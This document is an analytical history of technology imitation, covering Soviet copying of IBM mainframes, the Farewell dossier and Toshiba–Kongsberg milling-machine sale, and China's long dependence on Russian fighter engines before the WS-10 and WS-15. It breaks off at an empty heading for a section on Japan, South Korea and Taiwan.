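### Did cloning kill Soviet computing?

In the popular account, the Soviet Union had a promising computer industry until its leaders gave it up. TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* says that officials ordered scientists to copy whatever IBM did instead of trying to surpass the West. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that the 1967 decree diverted money from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware, and almost immediately crippled a whole branch of Soviet science. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, the official who had launched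 the Ryad project: "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

Bodrova and colleagues read the decree itself and found that it planned a large expansion of domestic production. Between 1968 and 1970, it called for 4,291 computers, including BESM-6, Ural and Minsk models, and for output worth 1.75 billion roubles. It set aside only 3 to 4 million roubles in foreign currency for the same period, to buy samples of chip-making equipment. It did order officials to negotiate for foreign licences, but these were for peripherals and production equipment.

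The government then failed to carry out its own plan. Industry was supposed to make 24,300 computers, build 40 new plants and reconstruct 56 others by 1975. That meant about 3,000 computers a year, nearly four times the CIA's estimate of Soviet production in 1970. In June 1969 Ivan Serbin, who oversaw the defence industry for the Communist Party, reported that funding had been cut to little more than a third of what the government had promised. Builders had completed 90,000 square metres of new space in 1968 instead of 126,000, and the institute leading the Ryad project was short of equipment and mathematicians.

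These cuts hurt the copies as well as the original designs, and they came before the first Ryad was finished. The gap Keldysh described was even older. Copying therefore cannot have caused the Soviet lag, though it might have made it worse. Bodrova and colleagues think copying IBM led to a gradual decline in domestic design. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about the decree, because a shortage of money would also have reduced original work.

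The date of the decision is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Holland wrote in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* (1974) that a senior Academy of Sciences official had leaked the plan to follow IBM about ten years earlier, soon after the System/360 appeared. Accounts also differ on whether there was a serious alternative. Przhijalkovskiy says nobody offered one to the 1967 commission, but Bodrova and Kalinov, in *How IBM Won* (2025), conclude from declassified papers that leading scientists did propose other options and the authorities ignored them. Przhijalkovskiy spent his career on the ES series and had reason to present it as the only sensible course.

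Users had good reason to welcome the copies. Goodman describes earlier Soviet card readers that jammed so often they were out of action half the time. With Ryad, ordinary customers could generally get disk storage and printers that handled the Cyrillic alphabet. They could also write programs in languages such as Fortran and Cobol instead of numeric machine codes. Publishers began printing 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on the system, when 10,000 had recently been a large run for a programming text. Factories in the Soviet Union and Bulgaria eventually made 16,919 ES computers, compared with 3,906 Minsk machines, the most common Soviet computers of the 1960s.

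Many users still got poor service. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by the number of processors it made, so its managers had little reason to send engineers to customers or to risk disrupting production by introducing a new model. An original Soviet design would have come from the same factories under the same rules, and would have used the same chips.

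Copying did make the industry more dependent in one respect. Once thousands of organisations had programs written for IBM's architecture, the bloc could not easily switch to another. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms, which were harder to obtain than manuals. The CIA predicted in 1980 that the bloc would have to spy on IBM more to stay compatible.

### The Japanese makers

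Fujitsu and Hitachi also built mainframes that ran IBM software. Hitachi had learned from an RCA licence in the 1960s, and Fujitsu invested in a company founded by Gene Amdahl, one of the chief designers of the System/360. In 1979 Fujitsu overtook IBM's Japanese subsidiary in computer sales in Japan.

Japanese computer makers also needed to know what IBM would do next. In June 1982, after an FBI undercover operation, American prosecutors charged Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and some of their employees with conspiring to obtain IBM's secrets, including design documents for its newest mainframe. Hitachi pleaded guilty the following year and settled a civil suit with IBM. Fujitsu was not a defendant, but IBM accused it of copying operating-system software. Arbitrators later set Fujitsu's total payment at about $833 million and allowed it to keep studying IBM's software under supervision.

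Both companies kept selling large computers despite the disputes, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought control of ICL, whose design Rameev had wanted the Soviet Union to adopt. The two companies in the disputes had come to depend on IBM for the architecture but not for the hardware, since they could make chips and processors that competed with IBM's.

Chips were one of the main differences between Japan and the Soviet Union. Japanese firms could also hire, visit and invest in American companies, which let them learn from the original designers. Soviet engineers had far less contact with those designers, and the institute in Moscow did not get its first System/360, a second-hand machine, until 1971.

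Customers were at least as important. Goodman notes that firms outside the communist bloc copied IBM's architecture to win its customers, who could switch to a compatible machine without rewriting their programs. Those customers could switch back just as easily, so Fujitsu and Hitachi had to offer machines that were faster, cheaper or better supported than IBM's, while a Soviet factory could count on selling whatever it made. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed, because Japan had better chips, more open contact and real competition at the same time. But it does show that copying IBM's architecture, and even getting caught taking its secrets, doesn't have to ruin a computer industry.

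### After 1991

Soviet computer makers faced Western competition only when the country was falling apart. Russian customers turned to Western machines, which were more reliable, and inflation left the factories almost without money. The ES-1130, finished in 1989, was five times as fast as the previous model and half the size, but its chips came from Vilnius, in newly independent Lithuania. Production ended in 1995 after about 230 machines. That year engineers in Moscow completed a single ES-1181, but there was no longer a market for it. The last ES personal computers were made in 1997.

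An industry with its own architecture would have faced the same inflation and broken supply lines, so the collapse is weak evidence about the effects of copying. Compatibility may have made it easier for customers to switch to IBM machines. According to Przhijalkovskiy, about 1,500 users replaced their ES computers with cheap second-hand IBM 4381s, and about 100 bought newer IBM mainframes. Compatibility also saved some of what users had built. Around 5,000 ES machines were still running in 1999, and former staff of the Moscow institute set up companies that moved old Soviet programs onto IBM computers.

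## Intelligence assessments: the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair and Soviet technology collection

Copying IBM's computers was part of a much larger Soviet effort to obtain Western technology. In 1981 French intelligence received internal records of that effort from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer of the KGB, the main Soviet spy service. The records list what Soviet engineers asked for, what they received and how much they thought it had saved them. Later in the decade, American officials estimated the damage to the West after a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold advanced milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Both sets of figures came from people with reasons to exaggerate.

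### Requests and deliveries

Vetrov, whose French code name was Farewell, evaluated stolen material for the KGB's technical espionage branch. Weiss, who worked on the American response at the National Security Council, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed 4,000 documents. Much of their content appeared in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

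Design bureaus in 12 industrial ministries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development. The VPK assigned the requests it approved to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), allied spy services, or trade and scientific bodies. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases. It approved more than 200,000 roubles for one selection of research documents on American missile defence. The ministries then evaluated what they received, and the VPK compiled the results in a yearly report. A separate programme bought larger numbers of export-controlled machines for production lines.

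Between 1976 and 1980 the VPK's collectors delivered more than 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of hardware, and fully met more than 3,500 requests. Estimates of their success rate differ. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says they at least partly met about a third of requests each year. An expert panel says in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that they fully met half over the five years, while Weiss says the KGB met two-thirds to three-quarters of its own requests. Unmet requests stayed on the list, which would make a yearly rate lower than a five-year one and may explain part of the difference.

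Soviet military researchers used only about half of the collected hardware and a fifth of the documents. About 90% of the documents were unclassified, but spies mattered more for the best material. Soviet and allied intelligence services fulfilled about 90% of the requests that the Soviets judged most significant. Those requests made up only 5 to 10% of all requests met. Similarly, the Stasi rated only a small part of what it collected "very valuable".

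### What the deliveries achieved

In the early 1980s, Western material helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. In several thousand of them, it raised the technical level of work already under way. More than a thousand projects shortened or skipped a stage of research. The material prompted several hundred new projects a year and changed the direction of about a hundred, so most of the benefit went to projects Soviet designers had already started.

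One of the biggest successes involved documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that these saved five years of development and research worth about $55 million. Engineers used the American methods in a radar for new Soviet fighters. The documents also prompted two long-term projects to design a new radar-guided missile from scratch, a possible sign that the gains compounded.

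Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense also found that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon, even though the research took less time. The resulting weapon might still be better. The office thought Soviet engineers were good at basic research but had trouble turning an advanced device into something factories could make in quantity.

The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. The VPK's purchasing fund was about 2.5 billion roubles over the same period, so the programme may not have paid for itself in research savings alone. But the VPK probably did not spend the whole fund, since most requests went unmet each year. The savings figure also counted only part of the material that arrived and left out the military value of better weapons.

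American assessments disagreed about the overall effect. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said the Soviet Union had narrowed the West's lead in nearly all key technologies. It expected Soviet industry to keep depending on the West for innovation, and noted that the number of requests was growing by about 15% a year. The National Academies panel judged that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and was not catching up. It thought that copying outdated Western equipment might have widened the gap, although many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. Both assessments fit a pattern of copying while staying behind better than one of compounding progress.

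Vetrov's documents also let Western governments interrupt the supply of technology to the Soviet Union. They expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Weiss says the KGB's technical collection in Europe collapsed. The CIA used the KGB's shopping list to supply sabotaged goods. Altered chips got into military equipment, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. A follower that doesn't fully understand a design is especially vulnerable to this kind of sabotage. Weiss proposed the operation himself, so his claim of "great success" warrants some caution.

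### Why both sides exaggerate

Soviet spies wanted credit for what they delivered, and a ministry that reported large savings could more easily justify its next requests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important, but it still thought the VPK's totals were conservative because they left out capital costs. The National Academies panel also warned that those who wrote the Farewell papers might have exaggerated their success to impress their superiors.

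American defence officials had their own reasons to describe the losses as large, since this supported tighter export controls and bigger military budgets. The Defense Department commissioned a study of how much the Soviet Union had saved and what countering its new weapons would cost the West. The panel and other experts found both its method and its conclusions unconvincing. American officials who repeated Soviet claims of success had little incentive to correct any exaggeration.

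### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Western countries and Japan coordinated their bans on strategic exports to the communist bloc through a committee called Cocom. One ban covered milling machines that could move along more than two axes at once. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn its cutting tool or the metal. With more axes, a machine can cut complicated curves such as those of a ship's propeller.

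Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, dates the first Soviet approach to autumn 1979, when a state trading organisation asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. The Soviet buyers insisted on electronic controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company. In April 1981, Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

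Both companies told their governments that the equipment could control only two axes and would go to a civilian plant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the first four machines left Japan in a less capable form and that Kongsberg employees restored their full capabilities in Leningrad. The buyers got far more help than thieves usually get. The deal included five years of service and spare parts, and Kongsberg sent staff to train the shipyard's workers. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), Soviet engineers also visited Japan four times.

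The sale came out partly because of a dispute over money. Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, lost his job and reportedly demanded payment for his silence. When he did not get it, he wrote to Cocom in December 1985. Pentagon officials gave a different account, saying they had pieced the story together from several clues. Japan rejected American evidence twice in 1986 and admitted the violation only after the American press reported it in 1987. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* describes a law firm's investigation, commissioned by Toshiba, that found secret meetings and burned records.

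Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year, which King's College London says cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. Police arrested two employees, and senior executives of both Toshiba and Toshiba Machine resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. In the United States, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that congressional negotiators had agreed to bar Toshiba from government contracts and Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years. Congress passed a trade bill with sanctions in August 1988.

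### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

Propellers make noise in two main ways. Pressure changes around the blades cause bubbles to form and collapse, which is called cavitation, and the blades make regular sounds as they cut through the wake of the hull's fins. More accurately shaped blades can reduce both, so the machines plausibly helped, but the dates do not support the stronger claim that the machines made Soviet submarines quiet.

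| Date | Machines in Leningrad | Quieter Soviet submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | None from Toshiba | First Victor III submarines enter service |
| 1981 | Toshiba and Kongsberg sign contracts | More Victor IIIs enter service |
| 1983 | First two nine-axis machines in place by December | First Mike and Sierra submarines launch |
| 1984–85 | Five-axis machines working by late 1984 | First Akula launches |

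The Victor III was already quieter than its predecessors several years before the first machine arrived. The first Mike and Sierra submarines launched too early to have started out with propellers from these machines, although the navy could have replaced the propellers later. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* links the sale to the Akula, which fits the dates better, but engineers had designed that submarine before the machines were running. American officials came to believe that the five-axis machines cut the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. If so, the five-axis machines are the relevant ones, and they began work only in 1984.

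A better propeller does not reduce the noise from pumps, gears and turbines, which shake the hull from inside. Engineers can reduce this vibration by mounting the machinery on flexible supports. Even some American experts who were alarmed by the sale credited part of the improvement to quieter machinery. Soviet engineers had foreign help with this work too. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists a sound analyser for quieting submarines among the GRU's acquisitions.

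The shipyard's other tools may also have mattered. Soviet factories were buying advanced Western equipment before the Toshiba sale, including a large order from Kongsberg that began arriving in Volgodonsk in 1978. The Toshiba machines were therefore not the first modern ones available to Soviet industry, though the Kongsberg order does not show that the Leningrad yard could already cut quiet propellers.

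Another explanation involves the naval secrets that John Walker, an American sailor, sold to the KGB. According to Wrubel, Walker's spy ring showed Soviet leaders how easily the United States could track their submarines by propeller noise, and they then looked for better machine tools. The National Interest's *The Victor III Class Submarine* says the Victor III drew partly on Walker's information, and Rule (2013), in *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, thinks this information led the Soviet navy to value quietness above speed. Rule's evidence is an account of a cancelled submarine project, and the passage he quotes mentions the new priority but not Walker. Still, learning that noise was a serious weakness could have encouraged Soviet engineers to make the whole submarine quieter.

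The machines probably let the shipyard make accurate propellers faster and in larger numbers, since each could reportedly produce at least a dozen a year. They did not start the quieting programme, and no public evidence separates their effect on noise from that of better hulls and machinery.

### How officials estimated the damage

A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to counter the gain. Another estimate put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

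The Pentagon figure measures the cost of restoring the American lead, not the value of the machines to the Soviet Union. It fairly measures the harm only if the machines caused all the quieting and the United States would not have spent the money anyway. If the machines caused a tenth of the quieting, a $30 billion loss would shrink to $3 billion. The navy would have spent some of the money anyway, because it was already designing a new attack submarine, the Seawolf.

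Japan disputed the American view of the damage, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. Japan had an obvious interest in a low figure, but parts of the American government stood to gain from a high one. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the affair recalled that many defence officials used and leaked the agency's information to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding, and that some members of Congress used it against Japan in a trade dispute. Later, when further evidence made sanctions more likely, officials who opposed sanctions pressed the CIA to revise its assessment.

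The evidence that the sale took place is much stronger than the evidence for any of these estimates. The same CIA officer wrote that a senior defence official first insisted Kongsberg was innocent but changed his mind when he saw the intelligence.

### Learning to build the machines

The Soviet Union did learn to copy some foreign production equipment. It obtained a complete set of machinery for making printed circuit boards, and its engineers copied the set for 11 production lines. They also copied an American machine for testing memory chips, which saved several hundred person-years of development. The National Academies panel warned that even a few machines of the right kind could help a country produce many others.

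But the panel also thought the Soviet Union was weak in automated manufacturing. It believed that American companies needed great care and a long time to duplicate their own production abroad, even with every detail available. Training helped the Leningrad shipyard use its new machines but did not necessarily teach Soviet toolmakers how to build them. The buyers' insistence on Norwegian controllers suggests they did not trust Soviet industry to supply an equivalent in time.

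Soviet factories had practical reasons to keep importing. Hanson explains in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that domestic suppliers tended to deliver late, neglect quality and provide no maintenance or spare parts. Once planners approved a foreign machine, they also provided the money, so the factory had no reason to choose a cheaper Soviet one. Imports spared factories these immediate problems but deprived Soviet toolmakers of demanding customers who might have pushed them to improve.

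Four decades later, Russia still relies heavily on imported computer-controlled machine tools. When Western governments tightened their export bans after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian buyers turned increasingly to Chinese suppliers. This looks like dependence, but the purchases of the 1980s do not fully explain it, because Russia's own toolmakers also lost much of their business in the economic collapse of the 1990s. Russia still designs its own nuclear submarines, so it has kept its ability to develop the finished product better than its ability to make the most advanced tools for producing it.

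## Production and trade data: Chinese fighters and their engines

Chinese factories could build copies of Russian fighters long before they could build engines good enough to power them. By the late 2000s they were making their own version of the Su-27, a Soviet-designed fighter, but many new Chinese fighters used Russian engines for another decade. The same state-owned industry made both the airframes (the body, wings and tail) and the engines, so conditions in China as a whole can't fully explain why engines lagged.

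### Copied airframes

China received its first Su-27s in 1992. In 1996 Russia licensed it to assemble 200 more from Russian kits, under the name J-11. The licence did not cover the Su-27's engine, the AL-31F, which China had to keep buying. After assembling about half of them, China stopped taking kits and built its own version, the J-11B, without a licence. By then its workers had years of practice assembling the aircraft.

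According to Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026), Chinese engineers developed the J-15, a carrier-based fighter, by studying a single T-10K, a prototype of the Soviet Su-33. China bought the prototype from Ukraine after Russia refused to sell it production Su-33s. Soviet designers built the Su-33 to take off from a ramp, but China's newer J-15T can also take off by catapult, which Russia has never used on a carrier. In airframes, then, Chinese engineers added a capability the original lacked, which is a sign of compounding.

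Later Chinese jets may also have drawn on stolen American data. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers who took files on the C-17 transport and the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. There is weaker evidence that China used such files in its own stealth fighter, the J-20. Unlike the two American fighters, the J-20 has small wings ahead of its main ones, so it isn't a direct copy, though the files could have helped with its shape or electronics. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) argues that a few blueprints would hardly be enough to reproduce such an aircraft without know-how in aerodynamics, materials, electronics and propulsion.

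The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023) says that Chinese engine makers were so far behind the rest of the aerospace industry that planners decided to put the J-20 into service with a temporary engine, at first the Russian AL-31.

### The Spey licence

Long before this, China had tried to learn engine-making with a foreign manufacturer's cooperation. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company bought a licence for the Spey Mk 202, which Britain's Rolls-Royce had developed for fighters in the 1960s. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) report in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* that the transfer went badly. The company acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from British kits, because it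 expected to learn what it needed by taking a few samples apart.

Rolls-Royce's advisers were baffled. They said a company masters an engine by producing it in series. Their hosts kept them out of the factory and visited them at their hotels to ask questions instead. In 1980 the Chinese side proposed developing a new version together, but Rolls-Royce saw no market for it. About 28 years after the original deal, China announced that its copy of the Spey, the WS-9, had passed certification. Series production began only in the late 2000s. In the meantime, China bought 90 reconditioned Speys for its JH-7 attack aircraft.

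The Xian company had more help than a thief would have had, so its failure is strong evidence that a design and samples aren't enough. But the company caused some of its own difficulty by keeping available teachers away from the work. That wasted much of the kind of advantage that some Chinese steel plants had gained from Soviet instruction.

Engine makers were also short of money and people. Cheung and colleagues report that China spent 150 million yuan over 20 years on the WP-6, the main engine of its fighters from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that this was about 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. Nuclear weapons and missiles had priority, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted the engine work that was under way. The break with the Soviet Union in 1960 had already interrupted the training of engine specialists. Even in 2010, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five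 experts on aircraft engines, most of them retired.

### Why engines are hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same engine weight. In a modern fighter engine, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The way the blades are cast, coated and cooled keeps them from failing.

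Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals. When a hot blade spins fast enough, the metal slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between these crystals. Engine makers avoid this by casting each blade as a single crystal. They pour the alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly lower the mould out of a furnace, so that the metal hardens from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage lets only one crystal grow into the blade. If the metal cools unevenly, extra crystals form and the foundry may have to scrap the blade.

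A copier with a sample engine can measure the finished blade but not the process that made it.

| Feature | What engineers can learn from a sample | What they still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Single-crystal blades | Shape and alloy | How to control cooling so that few castings fail |
| Ceramic coatings | Thickness and ingredients | How to make the coating stick through repeated heating |
| Cooling holes | Size, angle and position | How to make them without cracking or weakening the blade |
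| Service life | Signs of wear, if the engine has been used | How long their own parts will last |

Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, and manufacturers gain much of the rest by scrapping bad parts until the process works. They can know a technique and still struggle to use it routinely. EurAsian Times cites the author Abraham Abrams, who writes that the single-crystal blades of China's newest fighter engine have been very difficult to mass-produce.

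Small faults also matter more in an engine than in most of an airframe, because a broken turbine blade can destroy the engine, while a slightly overweight wing shortens the aircraft's range. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, point out that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Suppose a turbine has 60 blades, each with an independent 0.1% chance of breaking during a year. The chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%.

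Proving that an engine is reliable takes many hours of running. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one failure per 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours without a failure, or four months of running ten engines day and night. If an engine fails, they have to find the cause, change the part and test again. Stolen test results would help them choose what to test, but would not show whether parts from their own foundry were sound.

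The foundry depends in turn on suppliers of pure metals, bearings, sensors and control systems. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) describes fully digital engine controls, which Western manufacturers introduced in the 1980s, and rotors with the blades and disc made as one piece, which makes an engine lighter. An engine maker needs all of these at the right quality before it can ship its first production engine.

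### Three decades on Russian engines

Work on the WS-10, China's replacement for the AL-31, began in the 1980s. In January 2011, the month the J-20 first flew, Cheung (2011) wrote that Chinese industry had yet to start series production of engines such as the WS-10, although it claimed to have mastered their development several years earlier.

Cheung and colleagues say that from the late 1990s China bought finished Russian engines for immediate use while negotiating for production licences and joint development. It had previously concentrated on taking samples apart. Russia also agreed to build a plant where China could repair its AL-31s. The imports gave the air force modern fighters while engineers worked on the WS-10, but left it reliant on Russia for each new batch of aircraft.

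| Fighter | Origin of the airframe | Earlier engine | Later engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-11 | Licensed Su-27, then an unlicensed version | AL-31 | WS-10 in the J-11B |
| J-10 | Chinese design, reportedly with Israeli help | AL-31 | WS-10 in the J-10C |
| J-15 | T-10K prototype from Ukraine | AL-31 | Naval WS-10 in the J-15T |
| J-20 | Chinese design, possibly with stolen American data | AL-31 | WS-10C from 2019 |

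The J-20 with Chinese engines made its public debut at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, according to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026). *新世代ステルス戦闘機「殲20」「殲20A」「殲20S」の違いは何か？* (人民網日本語版, 2026), from the Japanese edition of the People's Daily website, says domestic engines have fully replaced imported ones in the J-20 family. Both sources are state media with an interest in the claim, but foreign specialists agree that the Chinese WS-10 became the J-20's standard engine.

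Naval aircraft were the last to switch to Chinese engines. Their engines have to withstand salt, humidity, hard landings and catapult launches. In 2024 China exhibited a test version of the J-15T at Zhuhai. In December 2026 it showed one in naval service with a WS-10 adapted for carriers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026). Observers infer from the aircraft's factory number that China has built at least 81, but the number alone can't confirm that.

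China does not publish the WS-10's failure rates or hours between overhauls, so evidence about its reliability is indirect. The best sign is that the armed forces use it in the J-10C, which has only one engine, and in naval fighters, whose pilots may have nowhere to land if they lose power. Commanders would have had good reason to keep buying AL-31s for these aircraft if they did not trust the WS-10.

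### The WS-15 in late 2026

Engineers intended the J-20 to have a more powerful engine, the WS-15. It should let the jet fly faster than sound for long periods without an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a J-20 apparently flew with two WS-15s for the first time on 28 June 2023, after years of delays. Janes, a defence publisher, cautioned that the poor image quality made this hard to verify. In January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, the manufacturer shared pictures of an upgraded J-20A in factory primer with exhausts that matched the WS-15.

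The J-20A is in series production, but Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, writes that it is unclear how far the new WS-15 engine has entered service. Two J-20As from an operational brigade still had WS-10s when they appeared at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026. The WS-15 may need more work, or the air force may consider later WS-10s good enough.

The most powerful WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, and the WS-15 at least 36,000, with a goal of 40,000. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* puts the American F-22's F119 engine at around 35,000 pounds. China has caught up with the F119 in thrust, but the F-22 entered service in 2005, and thrust is a poor guide to fuel use or how long an engine lasts. China's best fighter engine in confirmed service is its own, but it is probably still well behind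 the best American engines.

### What the arms trade shows

Trade data help check claims that Chinese industry can manage without Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tracks deliveries of major arms, including engines for combat aircraft. Its *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's arms imports fell by 72% between 2016–20 and 2021–25. China dropped to 21st place among importers, leaving the top ten for the first time since 1991–95, and its share of world imports fell from 5.2% to 1.3%.

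China had last been outside the top ten arms importers in the period when its first Su-27s arrived, so it was a leading importer for roughly the same three decades that it relied on Russian fighter engines. George and colleagues attribute the recent fall to China's growing production of its own major arms.

Russia's difficulties may explain some of it. Russian arms exports fell by 64% over the same period, which included the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war might have left Russia with less to sell. But if Chinese fighters had still needed Russian engines, a shortage of engines would have slowed production. Instead, Newdick describes the J-20 fleet as growing at an impressive pace. This is close to the direct test of dependence, which is whether the follower carries on when supply from the leader stops.

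Russia still provided 66% of China's arms imports in 2021–25, and China took 13% of Russia's arms exports. China has been slower to replace Russian engines on large transport aircraft than on fighters. *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service* (Kadidal and Narayanan) describes a Chinese engine that appeared ready to replace the Russian ones on the Y-20 transport. SIPRI's figures leave out most materials, components and machine tools, and they don't cover airliner engines.

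### The airliner test

China's dependence is much clearer in civil aviation. Its C919 airliner first carried paying passengers in May 2023, and every C919 in airline service uses the LEAP-1C engine, made by a joint venture of the American company GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. In 2025 the Trump administration suspended exports of aircraft engines to China, including the LEAP-1C, during a trade dispute. It later restored the export licences, but China had no engine of its own that could have replaced the LEAP-1C on the C919. Difficulty obtaining American export licences has helped slow C919 deliveries, according to *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet*, an article on the German site airliners.de.

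The Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, was supposed to enter service in 2020, and industry analysts now expect it between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the engine has completed most of the tests that China's aviation regulator requires, including tests of how it handles ice, water and birds, and could be certified in 2027 or 2028. Engineers then have to fly it on the C919 and show that the aircraft's structure, wings and flight controls still work properly. The regulator also has to approve the quality of series production.

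The CJ-1000A is meant to use 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but only years of airline service can show whether it does. An air force may accept an engine that burns more fuel and needs frequent overhauls to avoid relying on a foreign power, but an airline that did so would lose money. China's success with the WS-10 therefore doesn't mean it will soon compete with Western makers of airliner engines. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' Zhuhai base, said the purpose of the CJ-1000A was to secure supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace every imported engine.

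### Does complexity defeat imitation?

Earlier followers copied military aircraft much faster. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan and Japanese-occupied Manchuria, and Soviet engineers took one apart. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947. They were able to give it a Soviet engine partly because Soviet engine makers had worked under an American licence since the 1930s. At about the same time, Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines. A Soviet copy of the Nene soon powered the MiG-15 fighter, and engineers then developed a more powerful version of the engine. The Nene was advanced for its day, but its turbine blades were solid metal, with no cooling passages to reproduce.

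Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become too complex for countries to catch up quickly by imitation. They contrast China with Imperial Germany, which built a battleship to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. Weapons now contain far more components, they say, and imitating them no longer saves time or money. They expected China would not easily copy advanced American weapons or erode American military superiority any time soon. This contradicts Gerschenkron's idea that a latecomer can cheaply use what others have invented. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) notes that, if the argument is right, the advantage of being first is growing.

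The War on the Rocks article *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* explains why stolen files would not remove the difficulty. A modern weapon needs years of testing and refinement, because a very small imperfection can make the whole system fail or reveal it to an enemy. The turbine blade is a good example, although the difficulty there comes more from manufacturing the part than from the number of parts.

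The difference in speed between Germany and China may come partly from absorptive capacity and funding rather than from the weapons themselves. Germany in 1900 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the 1990s was poor and had badly underfunded its engine makers for decades. The Soviet Union of the 1940s also had experienced engine designers, which China lacked when it bought the Spey.

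Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Correspondence*, in the same journal later that year. Events since then have tested the argument harder, and it holds up well on speed. The WS-10 took about three decades, even though China had working AL-31s to study. In late 2026, nearly 16 years after the J-20's first flight, the WS-15 had still not clearly entered regular service. China should have needed far less time if stealing or buying designs were a quick way to reach the frontier.

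The same events are evidence against treating complexity as a permanent barrier. China began putting its own engines into production J-20s in 2019, the year the article appeared, and by 2026 it was using them in all its main fighter families. Chinese fighters' dependence on Russian engines lasted about three decades and has now largely ended. Copying supplied airframes to fly and engines to study, but sustained work on an engine China could make itself ended the dependence. The imported engines may also have helped by giving the designers time, since without them the air force would have had to wait for the WS-10 or accept worse aircraft.

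## Industry histories: Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

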